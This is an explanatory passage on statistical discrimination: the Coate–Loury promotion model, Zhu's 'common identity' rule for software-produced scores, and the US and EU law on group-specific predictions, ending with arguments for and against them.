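Gains can also vanish because a policy weakens the incentive to train. In Coate and Loury's promotion example, employers promote anyone at least 75% likely to have trained. They promote 84% of group A, where 80% have trained, and 16% of group B, where 40% have. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the workforce, and the government requires equal promotion rates. Because group B is small, employers raise its promotion rate to 84% rather than turn away good As, which means promoting two thirds of the Bs who fail the test. An untrained B now has a 73% chance of promotion and a trained one 100%, so training is worth $2,700 instead of $4,000, and only 27% of Bs train. That share eventually falls to 20%. If the government then ends the policy, employers go back to the strict standard for Bs, and the original inequality returns.

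Zhu (2024), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, looks for rules that avoid this trap. Regulators can't observe an employer's beliefs, but if software produces the employer's estimates, they can inspect those estimates and make the rules depend on them.

One such rule, which Zhu calls *common identity*, works as follows. For each applicant, the software calculates the chance that an A with this file has trained and the chance that a B with the same file has trained. The applicant's score is a fixed weighted average of the two:

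score(x) = α × f(A, x) + (1 − α) × f(B, x)

Here x is everything in the file except group, f is the software's estimate, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that is the same for everybody. The employer may choose any cutoff but must accept people above it and reject those below.

In the promotion example, an A with an unclear test result has a 92% chance of having trained, and a B has a 67% chance. With equal weights on the two groups, everyone with an unclear result scores about 79%. About 90% of these people have trained, because most of them are As, so the employer promotes them all. Bs then face the same standard as As. Training raises a B's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and 80% of Bs train. If the rule ended then, the employer would have no reason to return to a stricter standard for Bs.

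Requiring employers to ignore group would have the same effect here, unless the file contained clues to group, such as an address. An employer could then be stricter with people from certain neighbourhoods. In the model, once the software has a person's group, their address adds no information about training, so neither the two estimates nor the score depends on it. If the software learns from data without group membership, it will use the address as a substitute for group. Zhu proves that no rule is then guaranteed to work, because fair and unfair situations may look identical in the data.

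Zhu compares common identity with *equality of opportunity*, a widely used rule in machine learning that requires employers to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Both work when the software's estimates are accurate. If the estimates are biased against one group, equality of opportunity can leave the inequality in place, because those estimates also determine who counts as qualified. Common identity still works because the employer must treat people with the same file alike.

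These results are theoretical. They assume that the groups start out the same, that each detail in a file either reflects training or is only a clue to group membership, and that the decision maker gets all its beliefs from the machine. The last assumption is the main obstacle to using such rules against disparate beliefs. A manager who sees the software's score and then adds a personal opinion of group B would have beliefs that no regulator could inspect.

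### The law on group-specific predictions

The theory described earlier favours giving people with exaggerated beliefs a separate prediction for each group. The law makes this difficult, because two applicants with the same file would then receive different scores based on race or sex.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull summarise the two main ideas of discrimination in American law. *Disparate treatment* generally requires evidence of an intention to discriminate. Under *disparate impact*, a practice that harms a protected group can be illegal, whatever its purpose, if it has no legitimate justification or if a less harmful practice would achieve the same goal. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded many black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job.

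A group-blind prediction that leaves a large decision gap in place might raise a question of disparate impact, while a group-specific prediction invites a claim of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Federal credit rules bar lenders from using race or sex in a credit scoring system. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *SFFA v. Harvard*. Zhu notes that common identity treats people with the same file alike, which many legal scholars consider compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Zhu adds, however, that it is unclear whether the Court would accept software trained on data that includes race.

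In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order left the underlying statutes in place but reduced the pressure on firms to look for unintended gaps.

European law separates checking for bias from acting on group membership. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes software for hiring and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. It allows developers of these systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. That permission doesn't cover showing a manager different scores for different ethnic groups, and the EU's older equality laws generally forbid treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. Accurate statistics are not always a defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge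 men and women different premiums based on statistical risk.

Supporters of group-specific predictions argue that these figures would correct a manager who underrates women, and that withholding them preserves the stereotype without protecting the applicant. Auditors also have trouble telling whether decisions are unequal without data on group membership.

Opponents can reply that a group-specific score officially judges people by their group, which the law is meant to prevent. Where the true gap reflects past discrimination, the score carries that discrimination into a new decision. It also leads managers who had treated the groups alike to treat them differently, and an employer can't easily identify those managers. Gillis and colleagues, whose theorems support including group, accept that there may be reasons outside their model to leave it out.

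The two sides disagree less about using group data without showing anyone a separate number for each group. A firm could use the data to audit its software and managers, or to calculate a single score for each file. An audit could reveal that a manager's decisions were unequal, but the manager still couldn't learn from the single score how the groups differ. A manager who exaggerated the difference would have to learn its true size another way, such as from the firm's records of how its past hires had done, provided it had hired enough people from both groups.
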